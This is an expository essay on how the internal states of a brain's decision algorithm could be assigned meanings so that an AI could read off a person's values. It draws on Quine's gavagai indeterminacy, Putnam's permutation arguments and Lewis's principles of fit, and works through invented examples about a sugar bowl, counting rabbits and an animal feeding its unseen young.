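# What a Brain's Utility Function Is About: Assigning Meaning to the Variables of a Decision Algorithm

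## Why a decision algorithm needs an interpretation before it states any values

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a state of affairs. In decision theory, an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will come about. A rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

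Economists usually apply this scheme by watching what people choose. A more ambitious project is to start with a complete causal description of a brain, look in it for states and transitions that work like an expected-utility calculation, and treat the utilities found there as the values of the brain's owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, encouraged this approach early on in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), where he advised anyone puzzled about rightness to ask how the brain labels things "right". June Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines a detailed version, meant to give an AI an ethical goal. Ku grants that the utility function of a brain comes "couched in terms of the brain's own represented expressions", so someone still has to work out what those expressions refer to.

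David Lewis (1983) discussed this problem before the project existed. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he asked how to work out the beliefs and desires of an imaginary man called Karl, and the meanings of his words, from the facts about him as a physical system. Lewis added that he had first posed the puzzle too individualistically, because Karl is not the only one of his kind. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis's solution, Elliott (2023) allows the solver to use Karl's bodily make-up, his surroundings, his evolutionary ancestry and even what would have happened to him in other circumstances, as long as they are described without mental or semantic terms.

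Elliott also describes a common way of splitting the puzzle in two. One half is to explain what makes a state a belief rather than a desire, and the other is to explain what the belief or desire is about. Suppose neuroscientists have found the algorithm and solved the first half, so they know which of its numbers are credences and which are utilities. Nobody can say what the owner of the brain wants until someone solves the second half.

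### States, contents and interpretations

A decision algorithm describes a brain as a set of states that carry probabilities and utilities, together with rules that turn these into choices. An internal state is one variable of the algorithm, considered apart from what it means. Its content is the condition in the world that it represents, such as there being sugar in a bowl. An interpretation matches every internal state to a content. The matching must be complete because changing what one state means often changes what neighbouring states can mean.

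The extension of a concept is everything it actually picks out, so the extension of "sugar" is all the sugar there is. Its intension is the rule that determines what the concept would pick out in each possible world. Ku illustrates the difference with a standard philosophical example in the discussion under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021). "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well pick out exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning because it is easy to conceive of a creature with one organ and not the other. The distinction matters for reading values off a brain because a utility function ranks possible outcomes, most of which never happen. A list of the things an animal's concept has covered so far doesn't settle whether the concept also covers a newly invented sweetener.

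### The unlabelled bowl

Suppose an animal is in front of an unlabeled bowl. Its decision algorithm has three internal states, i1, i2 and i3, which stand for mutually exclusive possibilities about the bowl. The numbers are invented, and two interpretations appear beside them.

| Internal state | Credence | Utility | Interpretation A | Interpretation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 0.6 | 10 | sugar | saccharin |
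| i2 | 0.3 | 2 | saccharin | sugar |
| i3 | 0.1 | 0 | neither | neither |

The expected utility of eating is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.6. If walking away has a utility of 5, the animal eats.

Under interpretation A, the animal loves sugar, has little use for saccharin and thinks the bowl probably holds sugar. Under interpretation B, it loves saccharin, has little use for sugar and thinks the bowl probably holds saccharin. Both interpretations explain the meal equally well because the swap changes the beliefs and the desires together. Swapping only the desires would give the wrong prediction. An animal that is 60 per cent sure of sugar and 30 per cent sure of saccharin, and for which sugar is worth 2 and saccharin 10, gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.2 from eating and would walk away. The behaviour is therefore evidence about beliefs and desires jointly, but it can't reveal a swap made in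 both at once.

Suppose someone wants to help the animal and has both substances. A helper who accepts A fills the bowl with sugar, while one who accepts B fills it with saccharin. If A is correct, the second helper has delivered an outcome worth 2 when one worth 10 was available, even though the two helpers agree on every number in the algorithm and every step of the computation.

Offering the animal a choice between sugar and saccharin can't by itself rule out B. Suppose it takes the sugar every time. A defender of B can say that sugar reliably sets off i1, that i1 means saccharin, and that the animal therefore mistakes sugar for saccharin whenever it meets it. Most people will find this absurd, and they are probably right. But it is absurd because it credits the animal with a systematic mistake that isn't needed to explain its behavior, and counting that against B requires a further principle.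 That principle is not in the numbers, so somebody has to state and defend it.

Some of the freedom in the description is harmless. If we double all the utilities and add 5, they become 25, 9 and 5, and the value of walking away becomes 15. Eating now scores 18.2, so the animal still eats, and its other choices would stay the same too. These are two scales for one set of preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one set of temperatures. Elliott reports that Lewis also compared contents to temperatures. He thought of contents as labels that we attach to mental states to keep track of their causes and effects, as we attach numbers to degrees of heat. The numbers are unique once we have chosen a unit and a zero point, and that choice doesn't affect the weather. The worry about the bowl is that we may have much more freedom in assigning contents, and that the animal's welfare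 depends on how we assign them.

### What the pattern alone can settle

The philosopher John Searle argued that computer programs are purely formal and that syntax is not by itself sufficient for semantics. He could follow every step of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of the language. One can accept this premise without accepting his conclusion that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Lecture notes on Searle from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville give the usual reason for the premise, which is that the same syntactic system admits infinitely many semantics. In the bowl example, even if everyone agrees that the three contents are sugar, saccharin and neither, there are six ways to assign them to the three states, and all six give 6.6.

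Stuart Armstrong's *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020) describes the same gap in terms of information, using the example of a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, the undeciphered Minoan script. The encyclopaedia contains far more information than a short text written in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone, but it is nearly useless without that text. With both, a reader could understand the whole encyclopaedia. A decision algorithm without an interpretation is like the encyclopaedia without the short text.

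One commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that with enough Linear A nobody would need the bilingual text, because the encyclopaedia describes a world its readers share, and the pattern of its symbols would reveal the translation. Armstrong accepts part of this. He imagines two unknown symbols, one meaning either "rabbit" or "cooked meal" and the other probably meaning "fur". If the agent gives the second symbol a probability near 1 whenever the first applies, "rabbit" is the better guess, and if the probability is near 0, "cooked meal" is. Three isolated states are the worst possible case for this kind of inference. A real brain has an enormous number of states, densely connected by conditional probabilities, and many interpretations that seem to fit a single bowl will fit the whole badly. This structure may still not leave only one interpretation, however much of it there is. The best-known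 arguments that it can't, Willard Van Orman Quine's and Hilary Putnam's, don't depend on the example being small.

Brains, unlike encyclopaedias, are also connected to things. In the discussion of Ku's talk, a commenter illustrated this with a thermostat, in which a spring made of two metals bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. An observer can't tell whether the thermostat is meant to warm or cool the room without knowing whether the switch runs a heater or an air conditioner. Two thermostats could be identical inside and work against each other, so even whether their goals are consistent depends on the wiring. The commenter applied the same reasoning to people. An observer who met only a human with a device stimulating the brain's pleasure centres might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states, while one who met the same kind of brain in its ancestral environment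 might conclude that humans value nutritious food and healthy babies. The thermostat example is a good argument that the algorithm alone is not enough. It is a weaker argument that the surroundings are what must be added, because a brain, unlike a bent spring, also contains a model of the world, and Ku's proposal relies on that model.

### More things the animal might want

Sugar and saccharin are only two of the things i1 could stand for. An animal eating sugar involves a chain of events, and i1 could stand for any event in the chain.

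- A sweet taste. Then saccharin would serve as well as sugar, and so would any other sweetener.
- Calories. Then fat would serve, with no sweetness at all.
- The firing of taste receptors. Then a drug that stimulated the receptors would serve, with nothing in the bowl.
- The internal state itself. Then the kindest thing a helper could do would be to implant an electrode that kept i1 switched on.

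In the animal's normal life these things nearly always occur together, so its past behaviour does little to distinguish them. A helper with chemicals and electrodes, however, can supply one without the others. The list also shows why an interpretation has to be a complete matching. If i1 means a sweet taste, i2 can no longer mean saccharin, because saccharin tastes sweet and the three states are supposed to exclude one another. The second state would have to stand for something that excludes sweetness, perhaps a purely savoury taste.

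### What a theory of content must deliver

A theory of content explains why mental states have the content they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes what such theories try to explain, and most of those requirements apply to the animal with little change.

The theory has to pick out one interpretation, or a few that differ only in ways that don't matter to a helper, as two temperature scales do. If i1 could still mean either sugar or saccharin, the helper does not know which to put in the bowl. The theory also has to select interpretations using only facts that do not already involve meaning. Saying that i1 means sugar because the animal is thinking of sugar when i1 is active would assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

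A theory of what the variables mean must also leave room for error. In the encyclopedia's example, a person glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The representation is some state of the person's brain, its target is the thing it is aimed at on that occasion (the paper), and its content is cat. The mistake is the mismatch between target and content. For the animal, the target is the bowl. If i1 means sugar, the theory must imply that an animal whose credence in i1 is close to 1 in front of a bowl of saccharin is wrong. The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, does not imply this. If saccharin set off i1, it would count as part of what i1 means, so i1 would mean "sugar or saccharin" and the animal could never be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

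Next, the content has to reach outside objects. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid thing at a distance, which, according to the encyclopedia, is why the person walks over and sits on it. The person doesn't try to sit on the light or the retinal activity that causally link the chair to the thought. For the animal, the corresponding links are the firing of the receptors and i1 itself. A theory can allow that some creatures care about their own sensations, as some people plainly do at times, but it must also explain how a creature could care about anything further away.

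Finally, the theory must cover desires as well as beliefs. Whether a desire is satisfied depends on its content, just as whether a belief is true does. A desire for chocolate, for example, is satisfied by chocolate. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that aboutness cannot be a physical relation, because a physical relation needs both of its ends to exist. The sun cannot shine on a garden that doesn't exist, but a child can love Santa Claus. Desires often raise this difficulty even when their objects are ordinary, since a hungry animal may want sugar when there is none for miles. An account that ties i1 to whatever is present when i1 becomes active therefore needs a further step to cover desires.

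In the example, i1 has both a credence and a utility, so a theory that settled what the animal believes about the bowl would also settle what it wants from the bowl. This is a simplification in the model. In a real brain, the states that drive pursuit may differ from the states that track the environment, and then the contents of desires would need a separate argument.

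## Quine's argument that behaviour does not settle reference

The bowl example had only three internal states and very little evidence. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine gave an argument meant to apply to a whole language, even given all the evidence anyone could ever collect about how its speakers behave. He concluded that a language has many correct translations, which disagree about what its words refer to. The argument carries over to a decision algorithm if we treat each internal state as a word and the conditions that activate it as the occasions for saying the word.

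### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagines a linguist translating a language that has no known relatives and no interpreters. He calls this task radical translation. The linguist can observe only what affects the speakers' senses and how they behave. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess.

The linguist has to ask questions to test the guess. Suppose the language has separate expressions for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them at a time, so a linguist who only listens may never learn that all three fit the scene. The linguist therefore says "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether people agree. This requires guessing which words mean "yes" and "no". If the candidates are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them and see which reply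 is more common, since that one probably means "yes".

Quine thinks this works and is ordinary induction. He defines a sentence's stimulus meaning as the stimulations that would prompt someone to accept it and those that would prompt them to reject it. He speaks of stimulations rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same "yes". The linguist can establish that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning. The linguist can also identify the local words for "and", "or" and "not" by comparing when people accept a compound sentence with when they accept its parts.

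The trouble starts when the linguist moves from the sentence "Gavagai" to the word "gavagai". The word might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief segments of a rabbit's life), or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit. Quine argues that behaviour can't decide between these, roughly as follows.

1. The evidence for a translation consists of what speakers would accept and reject under every possible stimulation.
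2. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a stage of it and some undetached parts of it, and the reverse is also true. All three translations therefore fit the occasions on which people accept "Gavagai".
3. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit stage and to a rabbit part.
4. Questions about sameness and number could help. A rabbit seen on Monday and again on Tuesday is one rabbit but two stages. However, the linguist can't ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" without first translating "same".
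5. The linguist can translate the local expression as "is the same as" or as "is a stage of the same animal as", to suit the chosen translation of "gavagai". With either pair of translations, the speakers' answers come out true.

So when someone agrees that Monday's gavagai is "the same" as Tuesday's, they may mean that the same rabbit came back, or that two rabbit stages belong to the same rabbit. The linguist will never hear them say anything that fits only one of these interpretations.

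This shows at most that the linguist can't find out what "gavagai" refers to. Quine draws the stronger conclusion that there is nothing to find out, and for that he needs a further premise. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), he says that there is nothing to the meanings of sentences beyond what the translator's "fumbling procedures" can come up with. In practice, linguists would choose "rabbit" without hesitation, because they expect a short word to stand for a whole, conspicuous animal. Quine doesn't object to this as a working rule, but he denies that it is a law about how people speak.

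### Words and whole sentences

All three translations make the sentence "Gavagai" true exactly when a rabbit is there, but they differ on what the word refers to. Quine calls this indeterminacy of reference, or inscrutability of reference, and by *Pursuit of Truth* he considered it trivial and indisputable. Different readings of the words in a sentence can cancel out, leaving the meaning of the whole sentence unchanged. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument produces such cancellations systematically.

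The thesis Quine considered controversial is about whole sentences. It says that two translation manuals could both fit all the behaviour even if one translates a sentence in a way the other rules out, as long as differences in how they translate other sentences compensate. Quine found it ironic that "gavagai" had become the emblem of this thesis, because the example does not illustrate it. Real examples are hard to find because nobody is going to translate an unknown language from scratch twice. Quine mentions an artificial example from Massey, a manual that swaps affirmation with denial, "and" with "or", and "all" with "some", and so conflicts with the ordinary manual on every sentence. He thinks its weakness is that it has to treat the remarks people volunteer as things they are denying.

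The difference matters a lot for reading values off a brain, because a utility attaches to a whole condition. "There is a rabbit in the hutch" and "there is a rabbit stage in the hutch" are true in the same circumstances, so a helper who brings about one brings about the other. But the two interpretations of the bowl disagree about whole conditions, and one of them leads the helper to supply the wrong substance. Quine's method would probably rule out that interpretation. If sugar regularly activates i1, a translator who matches stimulations will translate i1 as "sugar". The method helps much less with sentences that no particular stimulation prompts people to accept. Quine's example is "Neutrinos lack mass", but I think much of what people value, such as fairness or what happens after their death, is in the same position.

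### Why Quine thought that inspecting the brain would not help

Quine's linguist only observes people from the outside, whereas June Ku's project starts with a complete causal description of the brain. Quine considered this difference in *Word and Object*, where he grants that in a bilingual person, a sentence and its translation may correspond to a single neural condition. In his view, this only means that the bilingual has a private translation manual somewhere in the nerves. Another bilingual could speak both languages equally well with an incompatible manual.

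He also argues that communication does not require similar brains. He compares speakers to bushes that gardeners have trimmed to the same outward shape, but whose twigs branch differently inside. Society trains people until their speech matches, but their brains can produce that speech in different ways.

In *Replies*, Quine (1968) agrees with Gilbert Harman, who defends his thesis, that beliefs and other mental states are hypothetical states of the nervous system. But he adds that anyone who reports a foreigner's belief or desire in English has to choose a scheme of translation. Noam Chomsky had taken him to be allowing physicists, but not linguists, a tentative theory that goes beyond their data. Quine replies that physics and translation both go beyond all possible observations. In physics, there is no higher authority on nature, so we adopt the best theory we have and call its claims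 true. But even if we knew the whole truth about nature, two conflicting translation manuals could still both fit it.

The comparison with bushes shows that different wiring can support the same speech, but this doesn't imply that one person's wiring leaves open what their words refer to. Anyone who rejects Quine's premise that meaning must show up in behaviour can count facts about the brain as further evidence of what words refer to.

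The compensating translation of "same" is harder to rule out, because brain states can be reinterpreted in the same way. Suppose neuroscientists find a state that stays active while a rabbit passes behind a bush and comes out the other side. They will naturally say that the brain is tracking one lasting animal, but a defender of rabbit stages can say that the state stays active for as long as the stages belong to one animal. More neural data adds more states that also need interpreting. Ruling out the stages requires a principle about how states connect to the world. Even a causal principle may not be enough, because whatever is causally related to a rabbit is typically also causally related to its stages and its undetached parts, as Williams (2007) points out in *Gavagai again*.

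### Evans, Fodor and the Quinean response

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, replied in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that behaviour rules out more than Quine thought once words combine. Take a brown rabbit with a white foot. English speakers would deny that it is a white rabbit, and we can suppose that the people in Quine's story would deny that it is a "white gavagai". If "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts, what does "white" apply to? Williams sets out the options that Evans considered:

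- White things. The foot is both white and a rabbit part, so the brown rabbit gives us a white gavagai after all.
- Parts of white rabbits. This gives the right answer for the brown rabbit, but now no house can be white.
- Parts of any white thing. Houses can be white again, but the foot is itself a white thing, so its parts are white gavagai and the original problem returns.

Evans also objected that a momentary rabbit stage has no past, so it is unclear how a speaker who says that a rabbit was running could be talking about stages. Crispin Wright and Mark Richard answered this in 1997, and Williams finds their answers convincing. "A rabbit was running" can mean that at some earlier time there was a rabbit stage that was running. "This rabbit was running" can mean that an earlier stage of the same animal as the present stage was running.

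Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, made a simpler objection to undetached parts in *The Elm and the Expert* (1993). If a language's word for rabbits applied to undetached rabbit parts, and its word for ears applied to undetached ear parts, then both words would apply to part of a rabbit's ear. "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" would then be true, but no speaker would accept that sentence.

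Williams tries to defend Quine by writing out the rival interpretations in full for a fragment of English. He answers Evans by making whether an adjective applies depend on the noun it modifies. A rabbit part counts as white if the whole it belongs to has a white surface, and the noun determines which whole that is. If a brown rabbit has a white foot, a part of that foot does not count as white in "white gavagai", where the whole is the rabbit, but it does in "white foot", where the whole is the foot. This interpretation matches speakers' answers, but it makes almost every adjective depend on context.

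The same strategy works badly against Fodor. Williams could let "rabbit" depend on context as well, so that it applies to nothing while the conversation is about ears. But the context can change in the middle of a sentence. Someone tugging the white ear of a mostly black rabbit could then truthfully say, "this is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit". Williams concludes that the undetached-parts interpretation faces serious problems but that the rabbit-stages interpretation survives, since it matches ordinary speech in all but unusual contexts.

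Anyone who wants to exclude stages must find a new kind of sentence that the stage interpretation gets wrong, or add a requirement beyond fitting what people say. Evans favoured simplicity, and held that words should pick out things whose boundaries speakers are sensitive to. The requirement about boundaries suits a project that can look inside brains, since researchers could check whether a brain registers where a rabbit ends and when it dies. Quine would presumably treat it as another working rule of translators, so a defender of the project needs a reason to think it is more than that.

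### Ten rabbits or five

Suppose a brain assigns higher utility to outcomes with more gavagai, and a helper can bring about either ten rabbits that live for one year each or five rabbits that live for three years each. If the brain values rabbits, the first outcome is better, because it has ten rabbits rather than five. If it values rabbit-years, the second is better, because it has 15 rabbit-years rather than 10.

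It looks as if Quine's indeterminacy has just become a practical problem. To see whether it has, we need to look at how the brain counts. Say that it goes through the gavagai one at a time and adds one to the total unless the new one is "the same" as one that it has already counted. To keep the numbers finite, let a stage be a year of a rabbit's life. (Counting instantaneous stages would give infinity for both outcomes.)

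| "Gavagai" means | "Same" means | Ten rabbits, one year each | Five rabbits, three years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | identical | 10 | 5 |
| year-long rabbit stage | identical | 10 | 15 |
| year-long rabbit stage | stage of the same rabbit | 10 | 5 |

The long lives rank higher only in the middle row. That translation changes the meaning of "gavagai" but not of "same", so each rabbit in the five-rabbit outcome counts three times. The last row uses Quine's compensating translation. The brain finds that a rabbit's second-year stage is "the same" as one already on the list and doesn't add it, so the totals return to 10 and 5 and the original ranking is restored. Williams argues that this way of counting is unproblematic for a follower of Quine, because the sameness relation only connects things that common sense already regards as one rabbit at different times.

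The helper would therefore act the same way under the rabbit and compensated-stage interpretations, so it makes no practical difference which the brain "really" refers to. The helper can go wrong if it takes one word out of the system and combines it with concepts from elsewhere. For example, it might learn from a theory of reference that "gavagai" refers to stages, count them in the ordinary way, and produce the outcome that the brain ranks lower. If it made a similar mistake with undetached parts, it would favour a few very large rabbits over many small ones.

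The interpretation in the middle row is also bad by Quine's own standards. Someone who meant strict identity by "same" would deny that Monday's stage and Tuesday's were the same, but the speakers in his example agree that they are. This evidence rules out uncompensated stages, though it doesn't distinguish rabbits from compensated ones.

Compensation has limits. Williams considers a rabbit called Mopsy that splits in two like an amoeba. The stage before the split belongs with both of the later rabbits, but the later rabbits do not belong with each other. On the compensated reading, "there are at least two rabbits" is true, and "there is exactly one rabbit" is also true on one standard way of spelling out "exactly one". The brain's counting procedure would return 1 if it started with the stage before the split, and 2 if it started with the two later ones. Counting whole lives by strict identity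 would give a single number, once we had decided what a life is. Two interpretations that agree about every rabbit that has ever lived can therefore disagree about the value of an outcome that has never happened. The helper can't work out which one to follow from the brain's past choices among ordinary rabbits.

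## Putnam's permutation argument applied to a utility function

Quine and his defenders built rival meanings for "gavagai" one at a time, and several of them failed on some sentence. Quine also had a method that produces rivals for a whole language at once, using a proxy function, a rule that assigns every object in the universe its own proxy, with no two objects sharing one. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument for the inscrutability of reference and quotes his recipe. A predicate that used to apply to an object now applies to the object's proxy, so if "Px" meant that x is a P, it now means that x is the proxy of a P. The wording of every sentence stays the same.

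A course handout on Quine, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), gives a simple example in which the proxy of each object is the whole world minus that object. "Harry" then refers to the world minus Harry, and "is tall" applies to anything that is the world minus some tall thing. So if Harry is tall, "Harry is tall" is still true.

Undetached rabbit parts caused difficulties because one rabbit has many parts. A proxy function gives each rabbit a single proxy and shifts all the predicates together, so the objections from Evans and Fodor no longer work. "Gavagai" now applies to the proxies of rabbits, and "white" applies to the proxies of white things. The brown rabbit with a white foot is still not a "white gavagai", because its proxy is not the proxy of any white thing. Its foot's proxy satisfies "white" but not "gavagai". Nothing satisfies both "rabbit" and "ear" under this reinterpretation,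 because a rabbit and an ear would have to share a proxy.

### Putnam's theorem

Hilary Putnam proved a version of this result that covers every possible world in the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He starts with a language and an interpretation I, which gives each predicate an intension. He assumes only that in at least one possible world, at least one predicate applies to some things but not to everything. He then shows that there is a second interpretation, J, which disagrees with I about what the predicates apply to but makes exactly the same sentences true in every possible world.

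1. Take one possible world and list what each predicate applies to there under I.
2. Look for a predicate that applies to some things in that world but not to all of them. If there is one, choose a permutation P of the things in that world (a reshuffling in which each thing takes the place of exactly one thing) that changes what this predicate applies to. Swapping one thing that it applies to with one that it doesn't is enough. If there is no such predicate, let P leave everything where it is.
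3. Let J apply each predicate to P(x) exactly when I applies it to x. For a relation such as "is on", do this to both members of each pair.
4. A simple statement is now true of x under I exactly when it is true of P(x) under J. Adding "not", "and" or "or" doesn't disturb this match. Neither do "something" and "everything", because P reshuffles the things in the world without leaving any out.
5. A complete sentence therefore has the same truth value under I and J. Repeat the procedure for every other world.

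Suppose a world contains a bowl, with a lump of sugar inside it and a saccharin tablet outside it. Let P be the permutation that swaps the lump and the tablet.

| Expression | Applies under I to | Applies under J to |
|---|---|---|
| "sugar" | the lump | the tablet |
| "saccharin" | the tablet | the lump |
| "bowl" | the bowl | the bowl |
| "is in" | the lump and the bowl, in that order | the tablet and the bowl, in that order |

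"There is sugar in the bowl" is true under both interpretations. Now consider a world in which the tablet is in the bowl and the lump is outside, and make the same swap. J still applies "sugar" to the tablet but now applies "is in" to the lump and the bowl, so the sentence is false under J, as it is under I. Under J, "sugar" refers to saccharin, yet the sentence is still true exactly when there is sugar in the bowl.

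Putnam's example in the book is the sentence "A cat is on a mat". *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes how he invents a word, "cat\*", whose reference differs across three kinds of world.

- If a world has both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat\*" refers to cherries there and "mat\*" to trees.
- If it has a cat on a mat but its trees have no cherries, "cat\*" refers to cats and "mat\*" to mats.
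- In all other worlds, both words refer to quarks.

"A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat. In the first kind of world it is true because of the cherries, and in the last it is false because quarks do not sit on quarks. Our own world is of the first kind, so "cat" could refer to cherries here without affecting when the sentence is true. This example covers only one sentence, and "A cat is asleep" would get the wrong truth conditions unless "asleep" changed as well. The theorem avoids this problem by changing all the predicates together.

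The linguist George Lakoff thought this result refuted any theory of meaning based on truth conditions, because changing the meanings of a sentence's parts ought to change the meaning of the whole. Abbott and Hauser reply that this rule already fails in ordinary English, where "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" have different parts but the same truth conditions.

The theorem alone does not show that reference is indeterminate. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, points out that Quine and Donald Davidson, who also used proxy functions, needed a second premise, that use alone determines what words refer to. The gavagai argument relies on a similar premise. Anyone who rejects this second premise can accept Putnam's proof and still hold that "cat" refers to cats.

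### The model-theoretic argument

Putnam had already reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), he imagines an ideal scientific theory that is consistent, predicts every observation correctly and is as simple and elegant as anyone could wish. According to what he calls metaphysical realism, even this theory might be false, because the world does not depend on our theories about it. Putnam tries to show that this possibility makes no sense.

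Putnam assumes that the world has infinitely many parts and that the theory implies this. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's sentences are true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains, the completeness theorem guarantees that a consistent theory has a model, and the upward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem guarantees that this theory has one the same size as the world. Putnam then pairs off the members of the model with the parts of the world. He lets each predicate apply to the parts whose partners it applies to in the model, which makes the theory true of the world, whatever the world is like.

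Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, notes that this takes hardly any model theory, since anyone can copy a model onto any large enough collection of things. He also notes that the theory doesn't have to be ideal, because the same procedure makes almost any consistent theory true.

The procedure depends on our freedom to choose what the words refer to. Bas van Fraassen, in another paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, illustrates this with a language whose only descriptive word is "water". In one theory in this language, for every number N, at least N things are water and at least N things are not. If there are only finitely many water molecules and every sample of water is a collection of them, this theory is false as long as "water" refers to water. Putnam's procedure makes it true by having "water" refer to something more plentiful. Whether that is allowed depends on the constraints on interpretation,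 and van Fraassen thinks such counterexamples shift the burden to those constraints.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, applied the argument to the brain. Cognitive psychologists often think of the brain as a computer with an internal language, which some call "mentalese". But a program for using mentalese refers only to what is inside the computer, so Putnam asks how mentalese predicates could apply to anything outside it. He concludes that if only the brain's theories and observations constrain these predicates, they have no determinate extensions. The argument applies directly to a decision algorithm, which also describes what happens inside the brain. According to the summary in PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam considered the conclusion that our words lack determinate reference absurd, and used it as a reason to reject metaphysical realism.

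Putnam's two arguments have different consequences for a helper. The permutation proof starts from an interpretation we already accept and keeps every sentence true in the same worlds. The 1977 argument only makes a theory true in the actual world, and may change which other worlds its sentences are true in. *Lewis on magnetism*, an essay about Lewis's reply, emphasises that the paradox Lewis was trying to dissolve is about whether our theory as a whole can be false, and so about the truth values of sentences. A theory of reference for individual words would not be enough to resolve it.

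### Permuting objects and permuting worlds

Suppose a brain's utility function is defined over sets of possible worlds. The condition that there is sugar in the bowl is then the set of worlds in which there is sugar in the bowl. Every sentence is true in the same worlds under Putnam's J as under I, so it corresponds to the same set under both. If the brain gives "There is sugar in the bowl" a utility of 10, it gives that utility to the same worlds under both interpretations. Permuting objects therefore can't change a utility function of this kind.

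As with rabbit stages, the helper only has to avoid interpreting one word apart from the rest of the system. Suppose the brain's owner loves a dog called Rex, and that under J, "Rex" refers to a cherry. J also changes what "is safe" applies to, so a helper who makes "Rex is safe" true still protects the dog.

Interpretation B of the bowl also swaps sugar and saccharin, but it exchanges whole worlds, so the utility of 10 moves from the worlds with sugar in the bowl to the worlds with saccharin in it.

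The decision algorithm can't detect this exchange because the interpretation does not appear in the formula for expected utility. If c(i) is the credence attached to an internal state and u(i) is its utility, the expected utility of eating is

c(i1) × u(i1) + c(i2) × u(i2) + c(i3) × u(i3).

The terms of the sum contain internal states, not conditions in the world. To rewrite the sum in terms of conditions, we give each state's credence and utility to the condition that the interpretation assigns to that state. Under interpretation A, sugar contributes 0.6 × 10 and saccharin contributes 0.3 × 2. Under B, sugar contributes 0.3 × 2 and saccharin contributes 0.6 × 10. The total is 6.6 in both cases, because only the order of the products changes.

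The permutation argument works for any number of worlds. Let C(w) be the credence and V(w) the utility of a world w, and let π be any permutation of the worlds. Define C'(π(w)) = C(w) and V'(π(w)) = V(w). Each product C(w) × V(w) equals C'(π(w)) × V'(π(w)), so the expected utility, which is the sum of these products, stays the same. With 20 internal states and 20 conditions to match them to, there are about 2.4 quintillion one-to-one matchings, all with the same expected utility.

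The conditional probabilities that connect the states of a real brain don't solve the problem. Armstrong's reader guessed that a symbol meant "rabbit" because another symbol, probably meaning "fur", was nearly certain whenever the first one applied. If we permute the worlds, the conditions for both symbols change together, and the second is still nearly certain given the first. Logical relations survive too, because a set of worlds that lies inside another still does after the permutation. The reader's guess works only if we add an assumption from outside the algorithm, that the agent's beliefs are mostly sensible and it doesn't, for example, expect rabbits to be bald.

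### Tying the states to senses and muscles

A brain is connected to eyes, a tongue and muscles, and a good interpretation should respect what they do. Lewis calls such requirements principles of fit in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). An intention to raise a hand, for example, should typically cause the hand to go up, and a state typically caused by round things in front of the eyes is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round. When sugar and saccharin taste different to the animal, principles like these count heavily against interpretation B, much as Quine's matching of stimulations did.

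Lewis then asks what these principles leave open. In a simplified model, he gives the agent a credence function C and a utility function V, both defined over whole worlds. After evidence E, the agent's beliefs are C conditional on E, and it ranks its options by the expected value of V under those beliefs. C and V fit the agent if, for any evidence it might receive, it would then take an option that ranks at least as high as any other.

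Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if the agent has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. He points out that fit depends only on the total credence of each group of equivalent worlds and the group's average utility, weighted by credence. We can therefore swap credences and utilities among equivalent worlds as much as we like without making the fit worse, so long as we move each world's credence and utility together.

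A hypothetical example shows what this means for a helper. An animal has a lever in its pen, and pressing it usually sends food to the animal's young, which live far away and are never seen by it. The table gives three interpretations of the animal, again with invented numbers. Each cell contains a credence, conditional on what the animal does, followed by a utility.

| What happens | Caring | Cruel | Indifferent |
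|---|---|---|---|
| Presses, young are fed | 0.9, 10 | 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 9 |
| Presses, young go hungry | 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 10 | 0.1, 9 |
| Doesn't press, young are fed | 0.1, 10 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 1 |
| Doesn't press, young go hungry | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 10 | 0.9, 1 |
| Expected utility of pressing | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Expected utility of not pressing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

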